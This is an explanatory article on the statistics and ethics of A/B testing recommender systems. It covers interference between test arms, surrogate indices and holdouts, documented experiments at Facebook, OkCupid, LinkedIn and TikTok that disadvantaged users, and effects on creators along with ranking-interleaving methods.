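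This is a theoretical result, and Ma doesn't estimate how often it happens. The model assumes that people who leave never return, and the result requires a large improvement for one group and a slight loss for the other. But a team could easily produce that combination by trying to help the users its recommender serves worst. If the test were large enough, reporting results separately for each group would at least reveal the loss among the well-served users.

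### Arms that learn from each other

Random assignment gives the two arms similar users, but it doesn't prevent interference, which occurs when one participant's outcome depends on which arm other participants are in. Friends can cause interference by sharing posts, and creators can cause it by changing what they make. It can also occur without any contact between people, because platforms usually train both versions of a recommender on the records from both arms.

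Suppose a music service has two songs. People click on song A 10% of the time and on song B 15% of the time, but B had an unlucky start, so its recorded rate is only 8%. The greedy version always plays whichever song has the better record. If it runs alone, it plays A forever and its click rate is 10%. The exploring version picks a song at random one time in ten and otherwise plays the one with the better record. B's recorded rate soon overtakes A's, and the version's click rate is then 14.75%.

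When the two versions share their records, the greedy one also learns about B. It now plays B every time and gets 15%, while the exploring version still spends a few plays on A and gets 14.75%. The greedy version therefore wins the A/B test. Once it is released to everyone, exploration ends, and the service will stop playing the next good song that has an unlucky start.

Jeunen simulated this with 11 items and five learning methods over two million rounds. With shared data, the greedy methods were among the best. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling, which explores more when it is less certain, performed best. A method that explored at random 5% of the time moved from last place with shared data to second.

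Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when the test favours the worse algorithm. For several standard algorithms, they prove that shared data reverses the result if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little, but not if it is worse because it explores too much. They also cite a field experiment in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries. People in the control countries started to consume more of this content too, although nobody had changed their algorithm.

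Keeping the data separate would solve the problem, but each version would have less to learn from, and the platform would need to train and store more models for every test. Li and colleagues suggest a less demanding check while the platform gradually moves more users to the apparent winner. If the average result across all users gets worse during this process, the platform has probably picked the wrong version. In the music example, the average would fall from about 14.9% toward 10% as the explorers disappeared.

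### Predicting the long run

Platforms can't wait a year for each of thousands of decisions, so they try to predict the long-term result. A surrogate is a short-term measure used in place of a long-term outcome, and a surrogate index combines several of them. The platform first uses past records to fit a model $\mu$ that predicts the long-term outcome $Y$ from the short-term measures $S$ and the user's background $X$. It then applies the model to everyone in the test and compares the average predictions:

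$$\text{predicted effect} = E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{treatment}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{control}].$$

Suppose that, in past records, each extra active day in a user's first two weeks is associated with a chance of still using the platform after six months that is 3 percentage points higher. If the new version raises the average from 8.0 to 8.1 active days, the index predicts that six-month retention will rise by 0.3 percentage points.

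*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two assumptions that this calculation depends on, besides random assignment. The first, surrogacy, is that once the short-term measures and the user's background are known, the arm the user was in gives no further information about the long-term outcome. The second, comparability, is that short-term measures and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the test as in the past records.

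*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, a hidden factor may affect both the short-term and long-term outcomes. People with a lot of free time visit often and also stay for years, so a change that brings in extra visits without giving anyone more free time will improve retention less than the visits suggest. Second, a change may affect the long-term outcome in a way the short-term measures don't capture. Suppose daily reminders raise the average from 8.0 to 8.5 active days, and the index predicts a gain of 1.5 points. If the extra visits do nothing for retention and the reminders eventually drive away 2% of users, the true effect is a loss of 2 points, a reversal that statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

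Comparability fails when teams start to optimise for the surrogate. One expert gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a platform that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, but that would break the link.

The best public test of surrogates comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the effects measured at day 63, for 1,098 test arms. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but most changes have no clear effect at either point, so a high agreement rate is easy to reach. Of the arms that would have been launched based on the surrogate, 79% also qualified for launch at day 63. The surrogate identified 65% of all the arms that qualified at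 day 63. These figures are compatible with 95% agreement. If 100 of 1,000 arms qualified, for example, the surrogate would identify 65, miss 35 and wrongly add about 17, so it would be right about 948 of the 1,000. Day 63 is also early compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

A surrogate index can work over longer periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a case in which the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months alone did not detectably beat existing practice. But estimates from ordinary usage records can be wrong. When Goli and colleagues used such records to estimate the effects of advertising at Pandora, more ads appeared to reduce subscriptions, although the experiment showed that more ads increased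 them.

Platforms can avoid some of these problems by using past experiments to learn how short-term effects relate to long-term ones, but they need many long experiments. Even then, if one group in a test happens to get more heavy users, both its short-term and its long-term results will look good, even if the new version does nothing. Across many tests, these chance differences create a strong but spurious correlation between the measured short-term and long-term effects. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both.

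The experts generally preferred simple surrogates, often just the early value of the long-term metric, because decision-makers distrust an index if nobody can explain why it moved. They also wanted at least a few long experiments as a check. The long-term outcomes in all these examples are retention, listening or revenue. To predict a long-term harm in the same way, a platform would first need long-term records of that harm.

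### What holdouts are for, and whom they expose

A holdout, a group of users who receive none of a platform's recent changes, shows whether the gains recorded in the platform's tests are real. If a platform tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 25 will show a statistically significant improvement by chance, and the platform will release them and record 25 gains. Comparing everyone else with the holdout would show a total gain of about zero. A holdout can also detect slow effects and changes that work against each other, though it can't easily show which change was responsible.

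*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that platforms such as Facebook keep holdout groups to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. These groups can last for many years, and the paper uses one of Facebook's as a nine-year experiment on the effects of advertising.

Longer tests and holdouts measure harm better, but they also expose people to it for longer. To reliably detect that a new version raises a 1-in-10,000 harm by 10%, the platform can put 16 million people in each arm or, if the harm occurs at the same rate every month, keep 410,000 people in each arm for 39 months. Either way, about 160 more people are harmed in the treatment arm than in the control arm before the platform has enough evidence. Stopping early would reduce that number only if the evidence became clear sooner. A short, small test harms fewer people, but the platform may then release the version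 to everyone without knowing about the harm.

If the new version is safer, the harm falls on the people in the holdout instead, as in Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality adjustments. The largest effects came from switching off the adjustments that push down clickbait and pages built mainly to carry ads.

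## What has happened to users who were given the worse version?

Large platforms run thousands of experiments a year, but outsiders have details of what happened to the participants in only a handful. These became public because researchers published the results, an executive wrote about them or a lawsuit brought out internal documents. They are not a fair sample, because companies prefer not to publish embarrassing results, which are the ones lawyers look for.

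### Facebook: fewer emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions can spread through written posts alone. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. In one experiment Facebook left out some of the positive posts by people's friends, and in a parallel one, some of the negative posts. For each user, the chance that any such post would be left out when the feed loaded was fixed at between 10% and 90%.

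Each experiment had its own control group, which lost about as many posts as the treatment group, but chosen at random. Roughly 47% of posts contained a positive word, so if a user in the treatment group lost half of the positive posts, a matching control user lost about 23% of all posts. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could have come from the shorter feed rather than its emotional tone. The control groups therefore didn't get the normal feed either.

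For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative ones. Leaving out negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the tiny difference in ratings between the two feeds in the 2023 Twitter audit. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effect still mattered because of Facebook's size, and estimated that it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

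Word counts are a crude measure of mood. They count the "happy" in "not happy" as a positive word, and people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Facebook made anyone unhappy. It is also weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because a near-zero average effect could include a larger effect on a few vulnerable people.

Facebook didn't tell the participants about the experiment or let them opt out. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy when they signed up. Forbes later reported that the policy didn't list research as a use of data until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment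 for its own purposes.

In July 2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an editorial expression of concern about the Facebook paper. The journal's editor wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

Kramer explained in a public post that Facebook had wanted to test the common worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel bad or left out. The company was also concerned that friends' negative posts might drive people away from the site. He apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it had caused. In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process for research on sensitive subjects.

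### OkCupid: false match scores

A month after the outcry over Facebook, Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, published a blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions. Rudder wanted to know whether the percentage identified compatible people or whether people got on because the site had told them they would.

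OkCupid took pairs whose true score was 30% and told some of them that it was 90%. It also told some good matches that they were bad ones. The false 90% score made people a little more likely to send a first message (16.9%, against 14.2% for pairs shown their true score of 30%). It had a larger effect on whether a first message led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as at least four messages. The table shows how often this happened.

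| True match | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Among the bad matches, the false label raised the rate by 7 percentage points. Among pairs shown a score of 30%, being a good match raised it by 6 points. The label therefore had about as much effect as the compatibility it was supposed to measure. If OkCupid had used conversations as its launch metric, it could have raised that metric by showing everyone a higher score, without matching anybody better.

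Rudder's post didn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise the percentages are. OkCupid didn't ask participants for permission, but it told them the correct score when the experiment ended. Rudder didn't apologise, and argued that every website experiments on its users because nobody knows in advance which ideas work. That is a good defence of testing the match formula, but OkCupid could have tested many formulas without showing anyone a score it knew to be false. The harm was probably small, mostly wasted messages and perhaps some disappointing dates, but OkCupid published no measure of it.

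### LinkedIn: who hears about jobs

LinkedIn's experiments show that testing an ordinary recommender can affect people's jobs. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) analysed experiments on "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. The experiments involved more than 20 million people between 2015 and 2019. The versions of the feature differed in how often they suggested weak ties, meaning people with whom the user shares few contacts or seldom interacts. An old theory in sociology holds that such acquaintances are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to know about the same openings.

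The researchers used the random assignment to estimate how weak ties affect job moves. Simply comparing people who had many weak ties with people who had few could have misled them, since an ambitious person might both collect acquaintances and change jobs. Suppose that one version leads to 20 more weak ties and 0.2 more job moves per 100 users than another. Each additional weak tie then accounts for about 0.01 job moves, provided that the version affects job moves only through the ties.

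Weaker ties helped people change jobs, but only up to a point. When tie strength was measured by shared contacts, moderately weak ties helped the most and the weakest helped less. Weak ties were more useful in more digital industries, while strong ties were more useful in less digital ones. The same version of the feature could therefore be better for a programmer and worse for someone in a less digital industry.

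During the five years, the people in the experiments formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The 600,000 includes jobs they would have started without the experiments. The paper doesn't estimate how many people missed a job because of the version they got, but with this many participants, even a slight difference between versions would affect many people.

LinkedIn didn't tell members that it was varying their suggestions. It told the New York Times in 2022 that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and that the research had involved no "experimentation on members". The last claim fits the later analysis, which used existing records, but not the tests that produced those records, in which LinkedIn randomly assigned members to different versions.

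### TikTok: a protection that 10% of US users didn't get

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to make it less likely to show someone the same harmful theme repeatedly. Many of the videos are acceptable individually and become a problem only in large numbers, so removing videos that break the rules doesn't solve it. That December the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of such videos. According to US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), who later wrote to the company, TikTok didn't disclose that it was withholding the change from about a tenth of its US users.

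The main evidence about this holdout is an internal review that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and later had to hand over in litigation. The review was under court seal when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on it in August 2026. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, puts the group at about 15 million people. (Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, puts it at 10% of all users, but the other accounts give 10% of US users, which fits the 15 million.) Carville also quotes TikTok's reason for the design, which was to balance safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU" (daily active users) and on other core metrics. The claim that TikTok wanted to measure the effect on use therefore comes from its own document and not only from its critics.

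TikTok wrote the review about one member of the group, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly selected his account for the experiment on 25 January. Staff wrote that his feed contained a large amount of dark content because the protection had, "by design", not taken effect for him. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, staff examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. They classed 73% as having themes that TikTok's rules allowed, such as sadness or personal struggles, and found that almost 10% broke the rules.

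His membership of the group doesn't establish what caused his death. At the general US rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 15 million would have roughly 2,000 suicides a year even if the feed had no influence. Nobody has published a comparison of the rates in the two groups, which would be needed to find out whether the protection prevented any deaths. The feed may still have harmed him or others.

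The review is much better evidence about what he was shown. But the published figures don't include a comparison with similar users who had the protection, so they don't show how different his feed would have been with it. The videos that broke the rules also point to a separate failure, since TikTok's moderation should have removed them for users in every group.

The Next Web reports that the test ran for up to a year. In the review, TikTok's staff recommended limiting such control groups to under 1% of users and the tests to seven days. They noted that even at 1%, at least 1.8 million people in the US would go without the protection. (That implies about 180 million users in total, while the estimate of 15 million implies 150 million, so the two figures must come from different counts.) Compared with a full year at 10%, the recommended limits would cut the total time people spend without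 the protection by a factor of about 500.

TikTok would have lost little precision by using the smaller group. If daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, as in the earlier example, comparing 1.8 million people with everyone else can reliably detect a change of about 5 seconds a day. Using 15 million people lowers that to about 2 seconds, a difference that would probably not affect any decision.

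Shortening the test would have lost more information than making it smaller. The effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size, so a week might capture only 15% of it. TikTok therefore had a statistical reason to run a long test but hardly any reason to run such a large one. Neither consideration required it to include minors.

A former leader of one of TikTok's trust and safety teams, who worked there during the test but hadn't known about it, made a similar criticism when speaking to Bloomberg. He said that A/B tests are common in the industry, but that this control group was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. According to The Next Web, TikTok didn't respond to these points directly, but said that the 2022 test was routine, that it had since refined its testing, and that it was "deeply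 committed to the safety and well-being of users".

Two months after the review, TikTok answered written questions from Congress, including how many suicides by users it knew of. It replied that it didn't believe use of the platform had caused any, and did not mention the experiment. The boy's parents had sued the company in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and the family has appealed. The ruling concerned the company's legal immunity and did not determine the cause of his death.

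### The senators' questions

In their letter to TikTok, sent on 19 August 2026, Blackburn and Blumenthal accepted that companies commonly test whether a safety measure works. They objected that TikTok seemed to be measuring how much the protection would reduce engagement, and that the group included minors, "presumably intentionally". The intent was an inference, because random selection would include minors unless someone excluded them, and the published parts of the review don't show whether anyone considered doing so.

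The senators' letter has 13 questions, and the answers to several of them would make it possible to judge the experiment. The senators ask for the start and end dates, the number of minors in each group, every metric TikTok used, any risk assessment made beforehand, and the results, including how much harmful content each group saw. They also want a list of all US experiments since 2019 in which TikTok withheld or weakened a protection. Their last question is whether TikTok still runs such tests on minors.

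The senators asked TikTok to answer their 13 questions by 1 September. On 5 September, Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a report on a Greek news site, said that Bloomberg had published the document that TikTok hadn't wanted the senators to see. News reports from October on the related lawsuit in New York don't mention a reply from the company.

### What New York alleges

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in October 2024. The original complaint accused the company of misleading the public about how well its safety tools worked, including one called "Refresh" (City & State, 2024). In May 2025 a judge struck out some of the allegations but let all the counts proceed, according to *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The ruling only allows the state to try to prove its case, and it came before the state added its claims about experiments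 in an amended complaint, which a judge ordered unsealed in October 2026.

TikTok's Algo Refresh tool is for people who want to reset their recommendations, for instance to get away from unwanted or harmful videos. New York State alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users who tried to turn on the tool, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the state, these users believed they had reset their feeds, and TikTok compared them with users of the working tool to see how the reset affected time on the site and advertising revenue.

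A placebo does have a statistical use here. Suppose 1% of users would press the button. If TikTok offered the tool to a random half of its users and compared the two halves, 99% of each half would be unaffected. The average effect would be a hundredth of the effect on those who press the button, so TikTok would need 10,000 times as many people per arm to detect it. Giving the other half a placebo button avoids this problem because TikTok can compare only the people who press. The placebo also separates the effect of a new feed from the effect of believing the feed is new.

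But this design draws its control group from the people who most want the protection. TikTok's earlier holdout was a random tenth of US users, many of whom would never have encountered a cluster of harmful videos, whereas everyone in the alleged placebo group had asked for a different feed. If they believed the tool had worked, they had less reason to try something else, such as blocking accounts or closing the app.

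According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager for digital well-being raised this objection at the time. The manager warned that users might find the test misleading, and wrote in an internal chat that the feature was meant to give people transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." If the quotation is accurate, at least one responsible employee saw the problem before the tests went ahead. However, the state chose this extract for its lawsuit, and the rest of the conversation might show how colleagues answered. New York also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users that it would reset them.

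The amended complaint also covers the earlier holdout. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) attributes those claims to Bloomberg's report on the internal review, so they don't independently confirm it. James argues that TikTok gave the people in such tests an experience "made less safe by design".

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a court filing, it confirmed that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. It said in a statement that it regularly tests new features, like most companies, to understand how they work in practice.

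The disagreement is partly about what to compare the holdout group with. If people in the group kept the feed they already had, the experiment didn't make them less safe than before. But if the new protection worked, TikTok chose to leave them less safe than the other 90% of users. The denial would be right on both comparisons only if the protection did nothing, and wrong on both if some people in the group had already received the protection and then lost it. The accounts differ on whether this happened. The Next Web writes that TikTok kept the group on the old version, while Carville writes that it switched the safeguard off. A record of when each user first got the change would settle this.

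No court has decided whether the placebo tests took place as New York describes them, or whether the holdout harmed anyone.

### What kind of test was each of these?

The companies did quite different things to the people in the worse-off groups, so it would be misleading to treat all of these cases as the same practice on different scales.

| Test | What the company did | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
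| LinkedIn's contact suggestions | Varied the mix of close contacts and acquaintances | Uncertain benefit |
| Facebook's emotional posts | Left out posts that the feed would have shown | Deliberate degradation |
| OkCupid's match scores | Showed scores it knew to be false | Deception |
| TikTok's holdout | Kept a new safeguard from a tenth of US users | Withholding a protection |
| TikTok's Algo Refresh (alleged) | Gave people a safety tool that did nothing | Deception and withholding a protection |

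Most tests of ranking changes are probably run without anyone knowing beforehand which group will do better. LinkedIn could reasonably expect some versions to produce more connections, but it couldn't know which would lead to more jobs, and that turned out to depend on the industry. People can still lose out in such tests, but the company hasn't knowingly given them the worse version.

Deliberate degradation means making a service worse to learn how much some quality matters. Bing did this by showing less relevant search results, and Pandora by playing some listeners more advertisements. The Facebook study is a less clear case. Facebook removed posts people would otherwise have seen, and it wasn't testing a feed it hoped to release. But it had two conflicting theories about how friends' good news affects people, and according to one of them, seeing less of it would have improved people's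 mood.

A test can deceive users whether the service they get is good or bad. Some of the OkCupid users may have enjoyed conversations that a true score would have discouraged, but they lost the chance to use that score to decide for themselves. The alleged Algo Refresh tests would be worse because the false information was about a protection, and children were among those who relied on it.

Tests that withhold a protection are the hardest to classify from outside, because a new safeguard may not work. TikTok said in December 2021 that it was still testing its change, and it could fairly have called the benefit uncertain at that stage. This defence gets weaker the longer a holdout lasts. Once a company has released a safeguard to 90% of its users, it has presumably decided that the safeguard is worth having, and the remaining 10% mainly help it to measure the safeguard's downsides or confirm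 its benefit. Facebook was in much the same position when it kept a group of users on fewer quality adjustments for two years, though the harms were milder.

The description that fits TikTok's holdout therefore depends on what the company knew when the test began and what it learned during it. The senators asked what evidence TikTok had at the start that repeated exposure could harm people, and what the experiment found about the protection's effect.

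## How do tests affect creators, and why is the effect hard to measure?

A test on users also affects creators. If a new version shows fewer of a creator's posts to the treatment arm, the creator loses those views without being in either arm. The loss is small when few users are in the test. For example, a change that would cut a creator's audience by 20% if every user had it cuts that audience by 0.2% if 1% of users have it. The loss can be much larger when a platform assigns the creators themselves to arms or changes the feed for a whole country.

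### What a creator can lose

Suppose a video creator earns $2,000 a month from advertising, in proportion to views. A three-month test that cuts their views by 20% would cost them $1,200. The platform usually doesn't announce the test, so the creator sees only the drop in views and income and may conclude that their recent videos are worse.

Creators could rarely tell from their own records whether a test had affected them. If a creator's weekly views normally vary by about 30% and a test lowers them by 10%, then by the earlier rule of thumb the creator would need 16 × (30/10)² = 144 weeks of records with the test and another 144 without it. Even where the law requires a platform to explain its main ranking criteria, the explanation wouldn't tell a seller which arm of a test they are in. Leaving the platform is also hard, because creators can't take their followers with them.

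Facebook imposed a much larger loss on publishers in October 2017. In Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka, it moved posts by publishers and other pages from the main news feed to a separate one called Explore. The main feed still showed ads and posts by friends and family, so publishers could get back in by buying ads, as Nieman Lab pointed out.

Filip Struhárik, an editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, drew international attention to the trial. According to The Slovak Spectator (2017), he wrote that several major news sites reached two-thirds fewer people in the first days. Social Media Today quotes his estimate that the sixty biggest Slovak media pages were getting about a quarter as many likes, comments and shares as before.

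The number of people visiting the news sites fell by less, at least for the larger ones. Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed* quotes Struhárik's later figures for Denník N, whose traffic was down 3% year on year in November and nearly 6% in December. Some other sites, mostly smaller ones, lost tens of percent of their traffic. Facebook had long supplied about 40% of Denník N's readers, but less than 30% in December. So for every 100 readers the paper used to have, it lost roughly 12 from Facebook and gained about 6 from elsewhere. The trial may not explain the whole shift, since Struhárik also said Google was overtaking Facebook as a source of readers everywhere.

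Publishers with few other ways to reach readers were more exposed. In Serbia, where the government dominated the media, almost all independent outlets had moved to the web, according to CIMA, a centre that studies media development. Their Facebook pages also lost engagement quickly.

According to PPC Land, Facebook replied in October that it wanted to try one space for friends and family and another for pages, and that it had no plans to extend the trial. It ended the trial on 1 March 2018. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) explained that users had been asking to see more from friends and family, but surveys in the six countries showed they didn't want two feeds. He also acknowledged complaints that the trial had made important information harder to find and that Facebook hadn't explained it clearly, and said the company would change how it chose places for tests. But the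 main reason he gave for stopping was that users disliked the result, so the publishers' losses might have become permanent if users had liked it.

A platform can also change the work itself. In August 2025, the American musicians and YouTubers Rick Beato and Rhett Shull said that some of their Shorts, YouTube's short videos, looked unnaturally sharp or smooth. YouTube hadn't told them it was processing the videos. Rene Ritchie, the company's liaison to creators, then confirmed on X that YouTube was running an experiment on selected Shorts, using machine learning to reduce blur and noise. He said the processing involved no generative AI and compared it to what a modern smartphone does when recording.

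This answered the question about the technology but not the complaint about consent. Someone who films with a phone can check the result before publishing it, whereas YouTube altered these videos after the creators had uploaded them. Shull worried that viewers would think he had used AI and would trust him less. YouTube couldn't detect this harm by comparing watch times for the processed and unprocessed versions, because a creator's reputation may suffer later and on other videos.

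### How a boost can look better than it is

A platform can easily misjudge how a change affects creators, because creators compete for the same attention. If a group of creators shares 100 impressions and the platform boosts half of the creators, any impressions they gain are taken from the other half.

| | Boosted half | Other half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| During the test | 60 | 40 | 100 |
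| If the platform boosts everyone | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The boosted creators get 60 impressions and the others 40, so the test shows a gain of 50%. But 10 of the boosted creators' impressions came from the others, and boosting everyone would leave the total at 100. This is interference between creators. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a boost to new advertisements.

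A smaller test would harm unboosted creators less but would be no more accurate. If the platform gives the same boost to only 1% of creators, each of them gets about 1.49 times their former impressions, and everyone else keeps 99.5% of theirs. Relative to their former impressions, boosted creators still get 50% more than unboosted ones.

Assigning users to arms instead doesn't solve the problem, because the two arms share the same creators and usually the same training data.

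### Splitting the platform into separate markets

One solution is to run the test on two small, separate versions of the platform. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google does this. It might assign 5% of users and 5% of creators to the treatment arm, and a different 5% of each to the control arm. Users see only work from their own arm, so boosted creators compete only with each other. In the example above, each half would keep its 50 impressions and the test would correctly show no gain. The shares of users and creators have to match, because 5% of users would have little effect on all the creators on a platform.

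The design assumes that a twentieth of the platform works like the whole. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Snapchat's parent company, Snap, tested this assumption on a large short-video platform. The researchers isolated groups without changing the ranking, so any difference had to come from the test's setup. The comparison group was 10% of viewers with access to 70% of creators. The table shows how much less the isolated viewers engaged with new and little-known posts.

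| Isolated group | Viewing time | Posts watched to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | −12.3% | −19.0% |
| 2% of viewers, 2% of creators | −29.8% | −41.8% |

The losses were about a tenth as large for the feed as a whole, because viewers watched slightly more of the established content instead. But platforms mostly use this design to study new posts.

Shen and colleagues' explanation is that a recommender with fewer posts to choose from has a worse best choice. How much worse depends on how exceptional the best matches are. If a few are far better than the rest, the loss is

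$$1 - p^{1/\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the share of posts that remain available and $\alpha$ is larger when exceptional matches are rarer. The 10% group had a seventh as many creators as the comparison group, and its loss of viewing time gives an $\alpha$ of about 15. The size of the platform isn't in the formula, so growth wouldn't reduce the loss. If the best matches are less exceptional, growth does help, but the data couldn't show which case applies. The formula also predicts a loss of only 21% for the 2% group, well short of the actual 30%, so it is too optimistic for very small groups.

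The formula implies that each arm needs 47% of all viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, so the platform can run only one test at a time. For posts watched to the end, each arm would need more than half of them, which is impossible.

Most of this loss cancels out when a platform compares two equally isolated arms. But the estimate still applies to a platform with poorer matches than the real one, and participants still experience the loss. Creators in the 10% group got 32% less viewing time for their new posts than similar creators whose posts could reach 70% of viewers, and creators in the 2% group got 46% less. The two groups also posted 2.4% and 3.6% less, respectively, although the company hadn't changed the ranking.

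### Merging two rankings

*A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* describes UniCoRn ("unifying counterfactual rankings"), a method LinkedIn developed to avoid splitting the platform. For each viewer, the system ranks the items with both the old and the new model. It then places control creators' items where the old model ranks them and treatment creators' items where the new model ranks them. Each creator gets roughly the position they would have if the platform used their version for everyone.

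When two items are assigned the same position, UniCoRn orders them at random. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, prove that no other design has a smaller average squared distance from the intended positions. An item's position is also off by at most half a place on average, when upward and downward shifts are allowed to cancel out. These guarantees apply to the full method, which scores everything twice. That takes a lot of computation, so LinkedIn used a version that rescored only the treatment items. In a test of a new ranking for contact suggestions, the team used this version to estimate a 0.13% rise in the number of suggested members who visited each week, but had no true value to check the estimate against.

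A small average error in position can still lead to the wrong decision. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, demonstrate this with four items and viewers who look only at the top two. The old model ranks them A, B, C, D and the new one B, C, D, A. B and C are worth 1 each to their creators when viewers see them, and A and D are worth 0.9. The old model therefore produces 1.9 and the new one 2.0. With half of the items in each arm, the expected results are:

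| | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.90 | 2.00 | +5% |
| UniCoRn | 2.15 | 1.74 | −19% |
| Wang and Ba's method | 1.90 | 1.98 | +4% |

UniCoRn favours the old model here because of how the conflicts happen to fall. Viewers see the control arm's version of a second-place item 87.5% of the time and the treatment arm's version only 62.5% of the time. To prevent this, Wang and Ba propose two principles for merging rankings, a technique they call counterfactual interleaving:

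- **Consistency:** an item that the old model ranks in a given place must have the same chance of ending up in each position as an item that the new model ranks in that place.
- **Monotonicity:** an item that its own model ranks higher must get at least as much attention, on average, as one that the model ranks lower.

They satisfy both by changing how the system breaks ties. When a control item and a treatment item claim the same place, the system checks where the other model ranks each one. If only one would be lower under the other model, that one goes first. If both would be lower, the control item goes first with a probability equal to the treatment arm's share of items. If both would be higher, that probability equals the control arm's share. In the example, B and C both claim second place. The new model ranks B higher and the old model ranks C lower, so C goes first. Viewers then see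 a second-place item 75% of the time in either arm.

When LinkedIn adopted this method, it found that its UniCoRn-based tests had put about 85% of creators in the wrong position, typically by two or three places. This is consistent with the half-place guarantee, both because shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average and because LinkedIn had been using the version that needs less computation.

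Wang and Ba's method assumes that an item's result is its inherent appeal multiplied by the attention its position gets. In all interleaving, every viewer also sees a mixture of the old and new rankings, so if the new ranking would make people visit more often, both arms share the benefit and the test doesn't detect it.

Interleaving can fail badly when the system adjusts itself during a test. Many platforms control how fast an advertisement spends its budget or a new video gains viewers by lowering an item's score when it is ahead of its target. If the new version works well, treatment items get ahead of their targets and the system lowers their scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, interleaving then underestimates the improvement.

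Zhu and colleagues observed a related problem in a live test at Tencent, a Chinese internet company. The test was of a steadier way to correct the predicted value of advertisements, which had done better in earlier simulations. In the interleaved test, treatment advertisements had 27% fewer views and 21% lower sales. The researchers attribute these drops to the feedback, and their records support this explanation. The correction was nearly the same for all groups at the start of the day, but by the end it was pushing treatment advertisements down. They didn't report the effect of a full release, so the size of the error is unknown. Platforms can look for the problem by scoring both groups with the same model and checking whether their average scores diverge over time.

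### Changing the order instead of the supply

Interleaving tests a new ranking, but a platform may want to test a change to the items themselves, such as higher prices. A customer who saw the same hotel at two different prices might feel cheated. *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2025) proposes a design in which all users can find every item and see the same version of it.

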